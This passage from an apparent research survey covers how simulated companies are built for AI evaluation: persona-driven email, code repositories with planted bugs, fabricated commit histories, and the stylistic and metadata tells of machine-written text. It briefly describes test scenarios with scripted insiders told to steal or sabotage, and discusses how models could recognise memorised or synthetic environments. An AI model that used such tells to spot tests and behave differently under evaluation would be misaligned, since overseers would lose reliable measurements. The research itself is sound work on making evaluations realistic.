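The same statistical model without any language model matched Enron's daily and weekly rhythms slightly better still. The language-model agents were better at short sequences of messages, which depend on who said what to whom. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A stronger model might time messages more realistically, but it would still need events in the company to write about.

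### Do the employees sound like different people?

Realistic timing doesn't help much if all the simulated employees write in the same voice. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as those personas. They compared the results with answers from 2,058 real people. For seven of the models, the personas' answers clustered more tightly than the real people's. The eighth model's answers were spread out, but mostly across combinations that real people rarely give. Adding personas did not help, and further training on role-play narrowed the range in the cases they examined.

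The models also exaggerated personality differences. With Qwen3-32B, personas with a high level of a trait differed from those with a low level by 13.7 standard deviations on average, whereas psychologists call a difference of 2 "huge". A simulated office could therefore contain a few crude types, such as the organised employee and the anxious employee, with many near-copies of each.

In the test closest to measuring voice, each persona wrote a self-introduction three times. Depending on the model, differences between personas accounted for only 17% to 51% of the variation in language, and the rest was variation among the same persona's three texts. Xiao and colleagues give no human figure for comparison, and real people also vary in how they write. They tested no frontier models or workplace messages, so the problem may be smaller in a current simulator.

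Longer personas probably won't make simulated employees more distinct. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) finds that extra attributes made personas more alike, and that simple personas better predicted reactions to advertisements, emails and social media posts. Giving employees different knowledge may distinguish them more reliably than describing them with different adjectives. In the billing example, Lena's email stands out because of what she doesn't know, and would even if she wrote exactly like Priya.

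### Polite colleagues and missing quarrels

Park and colleagues noticed that their villagers were too formal and too agreeable. Mei often greets her own husband formally and ends their chats with "It was good talking to you as always." When Isabella is planning a Valentine's Day party, her neighbours suggest a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, and she rarely says no. Later she says she is very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training that makes models follow instructions. They used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but Miao and colleagues suggest a similar cause for their own agents' tendency to write too much.

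A simulated employee who agrees to everything leaves no refused requests or haggling over deadlines in the archive. Researchers who need conflict usually script it. In one of Glasser and Lindauer's scenarios, layoffs shrink a team, and an angry employee who kept their job uploads company documents to Dropbox for personal gain. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues scripted their insiders as characters in a fictional crime series and added the insiders' activity to the records of real users. In Chimera, some simulated employees have instructions to steal or sabotage while doing their normal jobs.

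That may be enough for an alignment test, which needs one particular conflict. Everyday friction is harder to script and would probably have to come from conflicting goals. If Priya's bonus depends on launching this month and Omar's depends on how few faults reach customers, they have a reason to disagree every week.

Characters in Smallville do gossip. Over two days, the number who knew about the party rose from 1 to 13, and the number who knew that a villager called Sam was running for mayor rose from 1 to 8, all through conversation. Tom even talks behind Sam's back, telling Isabella that he dislikes him. In another example, John says that he, Tom and a friend have all agreed to vote for Sam. The examples may come from different runs. If both appeared in a single archive, nobody could tell whether Tom had misled his friends or the model had failed to keep his opinion consistent.

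Whether a simulated history includes silence and unfinished business depends on how the simulation is designed. Of the 12 villagers Isabella invited, only five came. Three of the others had something else to do, and four said they were interested but never added the party to their plans, as people often do. Chimera, by contrast, runs until the employees have finished all their tasks, and PersonaTrace turns every event into a record. Real companies abandon projects, and much of what happens in them never appears in anyone's mailbox.

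### Small errors over long runs

The villagers rarely invented facts outright. Only 6 of their 453 answers about whom they knew were false. But they did embellish, as when Isabella said that Sam would make an announcement the next day, although he had never told her so. If she had put this in a company email, her colleagues would have stored it as news from a reliable source and might have planned around it.

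Other errors increased as the characters remembered more. After learning about more places, some began having lunch at the bar, which Park and colleagues had meant for evenings.

Two days is too short to show how this develops over time. The longest of these agent simulations lasted about a month, while a realistic company archive covers years. Miao and colleagues extended their runs from 8 to 32 days, and the pattern of who wrote to whom and when stayed close to the real one. However, the simulation kept receiving real messages throughout, and a stable pattern of contacts doesn't show that what the simulated employees wrote remained true.

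A shared event log could limit the damage if employees also kept separate memories. In the billing example, the log would record that a tax fault delayed the launch, while Lena's memory would hold only the new date. A rumour would exist in people's memories but not in the log. The simulator could then let employees be wrong about things they had no way of knowing, and reject an email containing something the model had made up.

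## How are realistic code repositories and commit histories built?

Tom's tax fault from the billing example has to exist in the company's code as well as in people's memories. An agent that opens the code should find the faulty line, the day Tom added it, the colleague who approved it and the fix made later that week. The code also has to run, whereas a fabricated email only has to read well.

A repository holds a project's code and its earlier versions. Programmers save their work in commits, each with an author, a time and a message describing the change. They often work on separate branches, which they later merge into the main version or abandon. Most teams keep the repository on a hosting service such as GitHub or GitLab. The service also stores issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposals to merge a branch), colleagues' reviews, and the results of automatic builds and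 tests, including failures. After a few years, a repository usually contains unused code, configuration for old servers, and comments pointing to tickets and chat threads.

Git, the standard program for recording code changes, stores each commit as a snapshot of the files, the identifier of the previous commit (or commits, after a merge), the message, and names and times for the author and the person who saved the change. Each commit's identifier is a hash, a long number that Git computes from all of this, so changing an old commit changes its identifier and those of all the commits built on it. Anyone with a copy of the original history can detect such a change, but this check doesn't work on an invented history because there is no original to compare it with. Git also accepts whatever names and dates the user supplies, so a script can create ten years of commits in minutes.

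Making the commits fit together is much harder, because each snapshot has to be a believable program that follows from the last one. Real commits also spread across files and overlap within them. Lin, Zhou and Li (2026), in *AtomicCommitBench*, collected 800 short single-author runs of commits from ten mature Python projects. About 60% of the commits changed at least two files, and in 35% of the runs, different commits changed separate parts of the same file.

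Lin and colleagues also tested a simple program that sorts mixed-up changes back into their original commits. On an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is about chance, it scored 0.333 higher on artificial mixtures of unrelated commits than on real runs. A generator that writes one self-contained task at a time would probably also make the boundaries between commits too clean.

### Copying a public project

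The simplest method is to copy an open-source project, as TheAgentCompany did for its products. A full copy keeps the project's real history, including reverted changes and half-finished features. Researchers have also given real codebases to an auditor model to make alignment tests more realistic.

*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns public commits into training tasks for coding agents. The agent has to make the change itself, and the commit's own tests check the result. The pipeline keeps a task only if the original change passes those tests and the unchanged code fails them. After further filters for popularity and code quality, about 236,000 commits yield 30,000 to 60,000 tasks. RepoFactory, the system in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), keeps a repository only if all its tests pass in a fresh container (an isolated environment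 for running software) without network access. Such filters make grading reliable, but they also remove neglected projects, which an ordinary company probably has plenty of.

A more serious problem is that models may already know the project. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from popular Python projects. They gave each model a task's identifier and a few fragments of the issue, but no code, and then revealed more fragments round by round. Human experts checked whether the model produced details it had not yet seen. For every model, they found clear evidence of memorisation in more than 65% of the tasks. In more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the fix or its tests. Some of the weaker evidence, such as naming the right file, could come from good guessing, but a model is less likely to guess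 the text of a fix.

One obvious way to disguise a repository is to rename everything in it. Chen and colleagues built a translation layer that shows the agent new names for files, functions and classes, and converts the names in the agent's commands back to the originals. For example, the class QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" wherever else it appears. They also reworded the issue, reordered functions within files and rewrote some of the code without changing what it does.

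With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini solved 35.6% of the tasks, down from 46.8%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash solved 66.8%, down from 72.8%. The new names caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue had very little effect. In one task from the web framework Django, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguise had simply made the code harder to understand, using 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which suggests that familiarity explains the earlier drop. However, with so few solved tasks, the comparison could easily have missed a small effect.

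These results do not show whether models can still recognise a renamed project, because nobody asked them. The translation has to keep Python's own functions and the names of outside libraries, and it does not change the software's overall design. Some new names might also look odd, such as LedgerSuite for a database class. Anyone using a renamed project in a simulated company would also have to replace contributors' names, old issue numbers and links in comments.

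Stronger models may remember more. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, asked 13 models to build 186 programs from written specifications, without internet access. Each specification described a public project. The researchers then measured

containment = sequences of 12 code tokens that also occur in the original ÷ all such sequences in the model's code.

A token is a small unit of code, such as a name or a bracket. Containment exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks each for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the highest value was above 98%. Eight of the other models never exceeded 50%. A model that can write out much of a project from memory can probably also recognize when a fictional company's secret product is actually a public project on GitHub.

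Projects newer than the model avoid this, but only until the next model comes out. Private code, which some companies sell, should last longer.

### Inserting a bug into real code

Instead of waiting for real bugs, researchers can damage working software. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, did this with 128 Python projects. An agent installs each project and runs its tests, and a person checks the setup and confirms that more than 80% of the tests pass. The system then creates candidate bugs in several ways:

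- A model edits a function to introduce an error. About 56% of these edits broke at least one test.
- A model rewrites a function from its name and description, without seeing the original. This worked 35% of the time.
- A program makes a mechanical change, such as removing a loop or switching an operator (40%).
- A model undoes an old pull request in the current version of the code (34%).
- A program combines several bugs that already work (97%).

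The system keeps only candidate bugs that break a previously passing test. A model then writes an issue from the change, the test and the error output. This produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time, but the $1,360 paid for written issues for only about 10,000 of the bugs.

Bugs inserted on purpose differ from natural ones. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) tried to get closer to real bugs by asking an agent to add a feature to a project and keeping the cases where the agent accidentally broke something. The paper compared these bugs with four other sets.

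| Source of the bugs | Average files changed | Average net lines added | Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 1.2 | 5.6 | 70.8% |
| Real commits, reverted (R2E-Gym) | 2.6 | 36.0 | 63.5% |
| SWE-smith | 1.2 | −3.2 | 65.9% |
| Agent told to insert a bug | 1.3 | 12.4 | 54.6% |
| Agent adding a feature | 4.2 | 415.9 | 41.4% |

When a language model sorted the bugs by type, the accidental ones came closest to the real ones. They were much further off in size, partly because the size count includes the whole new feature as well as the mistake in it.

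*SWE-Lego* (2026) also had a model sort bugs by type. Logic errors made up 49.4% of its synthetic bugs but 29.9% of the real ones. Mismatches between parts of a program made up 12.8% of the synthetic bugs and 26.6% of the real ones, and mishandled input made up 5.9% and 16.1%. Mismatches are probably less common in the synthetic bugs because a generator that changes one function at a time will rarely produce the kind that comes from two programmers misunderstanding each other.

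How much this matters for training is less clear. Sonwane and colleagues started with a model that solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Extra training on accidental bugs raised its score to 51.9%. Reverted real commits raised it to 50.7% and SWE-smith to 50.5%, while deliberate bugs produced no gain. Training a smaller model on accidental bugs lowered its score from 41.1% to 40.4%.

In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), a model trained on SWE-smith did slightly worse than one trained on a much smaller set of real tasks. The paper concludes that real data is inherently more effective, which seems too strong because the two datasets differ in many ways. Recent projects tend to mix real and synthetic data, according to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025).

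A model can also learn to make better bugs. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to insert bugs and to repair them. With a plain instruction, it fell back on trivial one-line changes, so they told it to delete code or undo old changes from the project's history. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the reward for a valid bug is

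1 − 1.8s if some attempts succeed and others fail, and −0.8 if all succeed or all fail.

If a quarter of the attempts fix a bug, its reward is 1 − 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.55. The formula rewards difficulty but not realism.

Before the repair starts, the system deletes the project's history, because it contains the fix, and saves the damaged code as a single new commit. This is sensible for training, but in a simulated company, a large product with only one commit, made that morning, would look very strange. Keeping the history and adding the bug on top is not much better, because Git can show who last changed each line and when, which would lead the agent straight to the planted bug. A realistic bug needs its own commit from months earlier, an author who had a reason for the change, and tests that failed to catch it.

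### Writing a project from nothing

An invented project has no public original that a model could have memorized. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) describes a way to generate such projects in stages. A model proposes a program and divides it into at most five phases, the phases into modules, and the modules into tasks about the size of a pull request. An agent sets up the files with empty functions. For each task, one agent writes strict tests and another writes code that passes them. The next task builds on that code.

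Zhu and colleagues wanted clear tasks that a program can grade. Such projects are tidy because the instructions exclude graphical interfaces, vague requirements, documentation and deployment. The instructions also exclude simple applications that mostly store and retrieve records, which is what much office software does, and forbid using high-level libraries for the main work, as a real company normally would.

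Models can now write fairly large programs. In the test by Ding and colleagues, the original projects had a median of 7,360 lines of code, and a program counted as complete only if it passed every hidden test. Success rates ranged from 11.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 67.7% for Claude Opus 5. Many programs that fail still pass most of the tests. In *Zero2Repo*, a similar benchmark by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), 95 of the 121 fully graded programs that failed passed at least 90% of the tests.

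In E2E-SWE, the models' programs were usually much smaller than the originals, especially for the larger projects. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) finds that AI-written functions in Python, Java and C are about half as long as human ones and have fewer branches. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), AI-written files have more comments than human-written ones and less code copied from other files. About 27% of the lines in the human-written files were duplicates.

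These differences matter less for a company set in 2026, when real repositories contain plenty of AI-written code, than for a module that an employee supposedly wrote in 2014. The main problem with invented projects in general is that they lack signs of age. A program that a model wrote last week has no workaround for a customer who left years ago unless someone asks for one.

### Fabricating the history

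There seems to be little published research on generating complete commit histories for simulated companies. Flynt's 60-day run includes 53 pull requests with review comments, but its list of outputs contains no commits or source code, so an agent could read a colleague's review of a change without being able to see the change itself. *Git-Assistant* (2026) uses a random process that imitates teamwork to generate repositories in which, for example, a local branch has fallen behind the shared one. It does this to test a tool that helps people use Git, rather than to simulate a company's history.

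One possible method is to write the finished code first and then divide it into commits. Lin and colleagues tested agents on this task using large changes from real projects. The best setup, which used GPT-5.4, scored 0.46 for agreement with the original commits, compared with 0.34 for making one commit per file. Almost all the resulting sequences could be replayed without conflicts, but this doesn't show that the program worked after every step. The method also leaves out mistakes and abandoned attempts, since every line added in such a history stays in the final code.

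The alternative is to write the commits in order. Suppose the billing page from the previous section needs a history of 200 commits over ten weeks. Tom makes 110 of them, Omar 50, Lena 30 and Priya 10. The total includes 144 commits in 48 pull requests, 48 merges, and eight small changes that go straight into the main version.

An event log first sets out who works on what and when. A coding agent then writes each change, with access only to the earlier commits and the relevant ticket, and a script commits it under the name and date given in the log. For example, in commit 165, on a Wednesday, Tom changes how a page looks up tax rates. The tests cover only American addresses, so they miss a fault with Canadian ones, and Omar approves the change. Tom notices the fault on Friday and mentions it at Monday's meeting. On Tuesday, commit 181 adds a test with a Canadian address, which fails, and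 commit 182 fixes the fault. The page launches on Thursday.

The history then has to pass several checks:

- A program builds and tests all 200 commits, using library versions that existed at the time. Each commit has to pass, or the log has to explain the failure, as it does for commit 181. At two minutes per commit, this takes 6 hours and 40 minutes on one machine.
- Times have to fit each person's working hours, time zone and calendar. Lena can't commit anything on Monday morning, because she is at the dentist. Tom can commit at 23:00 if there is an outage.
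- Within each pull request, the final change comes before the approval, and the approval comes before the merge. Omar approves the fix at 14:10 on Wednesday and Tom merges it at 14:25. Review comments have to refer to code that existed when the reviewer read it. The eight direct changes need a reason for skipping review.
- A model compares each message with the change. A message that describes something else fails, but "more fixes" passes, because people write such messages all the time.
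- No commit may mention a ticket, file or colleague that does not exist yet.

It is safer to finish the code before writing the conversations about it. If the designers decide to plant the tax fault after finishing the history, they have to rewrite commit 165, which gives up to 36 commits new identifiers, and then test those commits again. Any chat message that quotes an old identifier then refers to a commit that is no longer in the history.

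A commit history can pass every check and still look too neat, so it should also include an abandoned branch, a change that someone reverts the next day, and an unused function that nobody deleted.

### Having people do the work

Many of these checks become easier if the work really happens. For *SlackBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) staged research projects in which people acted as project leads and coding agents as their assistants. Each agent session had its own Slack and GitHub accounts. The projects produced 14 repositories and about 3,000 messages. People wrote 35% of the messages and substantially rewrote another 35%. The researchers still had to replace real passwords for online services, reword messages that sounded like AI and correct statements that did not match the code.

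*The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026) describes a more expensive version, in which experienced professionals staff a fictional company. Teams of four to six people spend one to three weeks on a project, and the dataset links the first chat to the design document, ticket, pull request and review. The misunderstandings and fixes are real, but the history covers only a few weeks, so any older code the team inherits has to come from another source.

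## What gives machine-written workplace text away?

A tell is any feature that lets a reader or a model recognise a record as synthetic. Even in SlackBench, where people led real projects, the researchers had to reword messages that sounded like AI. Some tells are visible in a single sentence, while others appear only when someone compares hundreds of documents or opens an email's header. Few companies release their email, so most measurements of tells come from stories, essays and articles, and applying them to workplace text takes some guesswork.

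### Words and sentences

The most thorough comparison of human and machine grammar is *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic papers. Six models read the first passage and wrote 500 more words in the same style. The researchers then compared the models' text with the human author's second passage on 66 grammatical and rhetorical features.

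GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") 5.3 times as often as people did, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. A classifier using only the 66 features misclassified 4.2% of machine texts as human and 9.8% of human texts as machine-written.

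These models are old, and newer ones have probably stopped overusing some of the same words. The grammatical patterns are harder to remove with a list of banned words. They also vary by model and type of text. The classifiers did much worse on academic abstracts from a different model.

Machine prose is also less personal. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models had about 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than human essays. A person might write "I broke the build, sorry", while a model would tend to write "The deployment issue required a rollback".

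The closest evidence on business email comes from a game in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026). People and models played a human resources officer at a fictional company and wrote emails in five awkward situations, such as refusing a new engineer a private office. A model rated over 600 of the emails for empathy and formality. The machine emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while the human ones varied much more, and some were casual and cold. Some of the coldness came from players who were annoyed at failing repeatedly. Real officers would probably be more careful, although plenty of people in real offices are irritated too.

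The game also had GPT-4o judge whether each email achieved its goal. GPT-4o passed 23.5% of human attempts, compared with 48% for Qwen 3 and 54% for Kimi K2, the two best models. Several of the generators in earlier sections use a model as a critic. If these critics judge emails as GPT-4o did, they will tend to reject the curt emails that would have made the corpus more believable.

### Length and loose ends

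Real emails vary greatly in length. Of the 2,000 Enron emails sampled in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 34.4% have fewer than 50 words and 22.9% have 200 to 500. The median is 89 words and the mean is 127.

Model-written texts can vary much less in length than human-written ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a model's donation appeals averaged about 36 words, with a standard deviation of only 2.7. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), the length of research abstracts rewritten by a model had a standard deviation of 21 words, compared with 52 for the human originals. But abstracts that the model wrote itself had a standard deviation of 47, so model-written texts aren't always this uniform.

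Sometimes the instructions given to the model create the giveaway. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) describes 19,800 synthetic emails in three lengths: 4–8, 10–16 and 25–40 sentences. If the model followed its instructions, the set contains no 20-sentence emails and no one-sentence replies such as "Fine by me."

Models also tend to write complete documents, using every fact in the prompt and adding a greeting and an offer of further help. There seems to be little direct measurement of this in office email. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that, in scientific writing, models are less likely than people to write references and often remove existing ones when asked to improve a text. The features in that study separated human from machine text only weakly (0.65, where 0.5 is chance). But if models also leave out references in office writing, their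 emails will have fewer phrases like "the numbers Dana sent on the 14th", which only a colleague would understand.

### The same names and ideas

A single machine-written text can have a more varied vocabulary than a human one. In one group of texts in *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, models scored 191 on a measure of lexical diversity and people scored 97. But *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds that across a whole collection, people use a wider range of words and phrases, while models keep returning to stock ones. Checking documents one at a time could therefore make a repetitive corpus seem unusually varied.

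Names are the easiest repetition to spot. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked 20 versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini for fictional experts, with 30 prompts of each kind per version. Claude Sonnet 4 named Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers when asked for a single expert, and both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in 23% when asked for a pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne 93% of the time.

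In a similar test described in *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude 100 times to name a spaceship pilot in a novel, and 31 of the answers were Kira Voss. Brzozowski and Chung report that when the character was a software developer, all 100 answers were Marcus Chen.

These defaults change between versions. By Claude Sonnet 4.6, Elena Vasquez was down to 6%. A staff list can therefore suggest which model wrote it and roughly when, even if the company's records say these people were hired in 2012. Some real people are called Marcus Chen, so one name proves nothing, but a company where Marcus Chen runs engineering and Elena Vasquez runs research is more suspicious.

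Models also repeat plots. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using five versions of the prompt "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker". Over half had a lighthouse. The effect should be weaker for office prompts, which contain more detail. Nobody seems to have done an equivalent count of what goes wrong at invented companies.

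Researchers disagree more about how similar models are to one another. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, where 1 is identical. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases.

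*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores lack a fair comparison. Two answers to the same request that express different ideas already have a similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. A score of 0.8 looks extreme when compared with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11. The original study also had no human answers for comparison.

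The objection is good, but it doesn't account for a fair amount of the repetition. The original pairs still exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In the critics' own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so that figure should be compared with the rate in human writing. For a synthetic company, counting the most common names, openings and incidents is probably more informative than averaging similarity, as long as someone makes the same count in real archives.

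### Headers, times and attachments

Studies of machine-written email rarely cover metadata, because researchers usually remove it first. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, used a version of the Enron emails without headers, signatures or routine greetings. *Beyond checkmate* (2025) left out forwarded messages, bulk mail and anything with an attachment. These exclusions make sense for a study of style, but they mean that neither study measured what may be the easiest signs of machine writing for an agent to check.

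A real email's header normally contains a unique identifier, the identifier of the message it answers, and a timestamp from each server that handled it. A generator that writes only a sender, recipient, date and subject leaves most of this out. If a model picks the times, they may fall too often on the hour or half-hour. Another common giveaway would be an email that says "see attached" when nothing is attached.

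*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* used a model to fill in missing link and attachment fields in emails. This is enough for testing whether a model can classify an email as spam, but may not be enough for an office agent, which may try to open the attachment and would need an actual file.

Metadata also has to fit the person. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (Dube, 2025) describes security systems that learn each employee's usual sending times, recipients, formatting, and signature to flag impostors. A simulated employee whose signature changes every week would look like an impostor to these systems.

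A document's metadata can contradict the date written on it. On Zenodo, a public research repository, Brzozowski and Chung identified 1,655 papers under invented authors, with Elena Vasquez the most frequent. The papers had listed publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but for 99% of them the registration service's timestamp was from March or April 2026. An invented company has the same problem if a memo is dated 2019 but its file properties show that it was created last Tuesday.

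### Why models settle on the same answers

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a text in many styles. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Reinhart and colleagues compared Llama 3 models from both stages and found that the base models used most features at rates much closer to human rates than the further-trained models did. The later training therefore seems to create much of the machine style.

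Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a reason: people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text, even when it is no better. Their model of the rating that answer y receives for prompt x is

r(x, y) = true quality + α log π(y | x) + noise,

where π(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives the answer, and α measures the raters' taste for the typical. To estimate α, they used 6,874 pairs of answers whose correctness raters had scored equally. It came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters did find the more typical answer more helpful.

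Training on such ratings usually includes a penalty, β, for moving away from the base model. The best strategy under that training gives each answer a probability proportional to

π(y | x)^γ × exp(true quality ÷ β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally good, only the first part matters, and because γ is greater than 1, it makes the most common answers more common. Suppose a base model opens a status email in three equally good ways, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 3, these become about 78%, 17% and 5%.

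A generator that sends 500 separate requests draws from that narrower distribution 500 times. No request includes the earlier outputs, so the model can use the first opening 300 times, whereas a person would probably get bored and vary it.

Exaggeration of what was already typical is probably not the whole explanation, because the names that models overuse are not common in ordinary text. "Elias" is about 900 times more frequent in the machine-written stories that Hamilton and Mimno studied than in contemporary novels, and it is also rare in the web text that models learn from. They looked for the source in the public training data of OLMo 3, one of their four models. Of the 78,958 stories in its later training, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the examples for imitation, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the final reinforcement-learning stage. They suspect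 that models write about characters such as lighthouse keepers because training steers them away from copyrighted characters and adult content, but they have not tested this.

### Remedies and the tells they create

Banning the usual names is the obvious fix. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested it along with other methods on 20 models and 44,782 stories. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

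Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) ÷ N(N − 1),

where cᵢ is the number of characters with name i, and N is the number of all named characters.

Without any remedy, the chance of two people sharing a name was 7.3%. In a company of 50, which has 1,225 possible pairs of employees, about 89 pairs would share a name. Telling each model to avoid the 20 names it used most nearly eliminated those names, but new ones replaced them. Gemma, for example, began using "Hemlock". The new names were also more unusual. In English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in US birth records fell from 52% to 20%. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help.

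Keeping count of the names worked much better. The model wrote each story with placeholders and then proposed five sets of names. A program rejected any set with a name that had already reached 2% of the total, then chose the remaining set that the model rated most likely. This reduced the chance of a match to 0.4% and kept 44% of the English names in the birth records, but used about 3.3 times as many tokens.

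For a company, it is simpler to have a program draw names from a population register, in proportion to how common they are among people of the right age and country. This also produces a realistic number of repeated names, whereas a method that only avoids repetition would eventually give everyone in the office a different first name.

**Varied seeds and personas.** Giving a model concrete material to write from seems to reduce repetition more than giving it a persona. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that the share of near-duplicate stories rose from 38% to 71% when the prompts no longer included five pictograms to work into the plot. An event log can serve the same purpose for emails. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery. The number of independent directions in which the answers varied, as measured from embeddings, rose from 44 to 120, but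 the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

Real examples in the prompt help somewhat. Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of a real person's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite another text in that person's style, using four kinds of prompt. But programs that verify authorship did not attribute the imitations to that person. Some rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people, partly because GPT-4o's vocabulary was too varied.

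Nguyen and colleagues tried something similar with a small Qwen model and curt human emails. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Adding examples to the prompt reduced the perplexity of the human emails from 39.0 to 10.8, but the model's own attempts at curt emails scored only about 2.4. The examples helped the model predict the human emails, but it was still unlikely to write them itself. Reusing the same few examples in every prompt may also spread their phrases throughout the simulated company.

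Base models avoid much of the chat-model style. In tests by Reinhart and colleagues, a simple classifier was about 75% accurate at telling Llama base-model text from human text, and well over 90% accurate for the other models. But base models are hard to direct, which is a serious drawback when every email has to match a log. They also get stuck repeating themselves. One Llama text repeated the name Deborah 308 times.

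Another remedy is to ask for several answers at once. In verbalized sampling, the prompt requests several answers, for example five, with a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as ordinary prompts and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The benefit may come from requesting several answers rather than from the probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), simply asking for many answers did about as well. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 87.2%.

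Either version is useful for listing incidents, subject lines or reasons for a delay, but can't produce a thousand full emails in one request, because quality drops when the list gets too long. Some repetition is realistic. A real inbox contains the same timesheet reminder every Friday, and a generator that avoids all repetition will leave it out.

Adding deliberate errors to synthetic text is popular, but there seems to be little evidence on whether it makes a corpus more convincing. A murder case that Zeng and Nini describe suggests why it might not. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists could tell the two apart because his semicolons had a different grammatical function. Adding typos to 3% of every employee's words is a cruder version of the same mistake, because real errors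 depend on the writer, the device and how much of a hurry the writer is in.

**Several generating models.** Different models have different default names and some differences in grammar, so using several should add variety, though less if the models share ideas, as Jiang and colleagues argue. It can also create noticeable inconsistencies in style. When six models imitated human reviewers in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), each model's reviews formed a separate cluster. If one model writes for sales and another for engineering, everyone in each department will share that model's style. If the models take turns writing as the same employee, that person's style will change from one email to the next. Giving each employee a fixed model seems better, but a company of 500 would still have only a handful of underlying styles.

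### When real employees write with AI

All this assumes that real workplace text sounds human, which is becoming less true. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that by late 2024, models had written or modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases, about 18% in consumers' financial complaints and just under 10% in small firms' job postings. The growth appeared to have levelled off by then, although the study notes that newer models may just be harder to detect.

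AI-assisted writing is even more common in science. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports that almost 90% of papers in a large biomedical archive showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing by the end of 2025. The effect on style resembles the one in synthetic corpora. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, which found that AI tools make people's writing more similar without changing its overall meaning. Similarly, when models rewrote people's emails in the human resources game, the emails became more formal and more empathetic.

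So a participial clause or an unusually kind refusal no longer proves that a workplace is fake. As with code, a simulated company set in 2026 should probably contain some machine-written prose, more in announcements than in quick chat replies. But these estimates cover published or submitted text, and internal email could be quite different.

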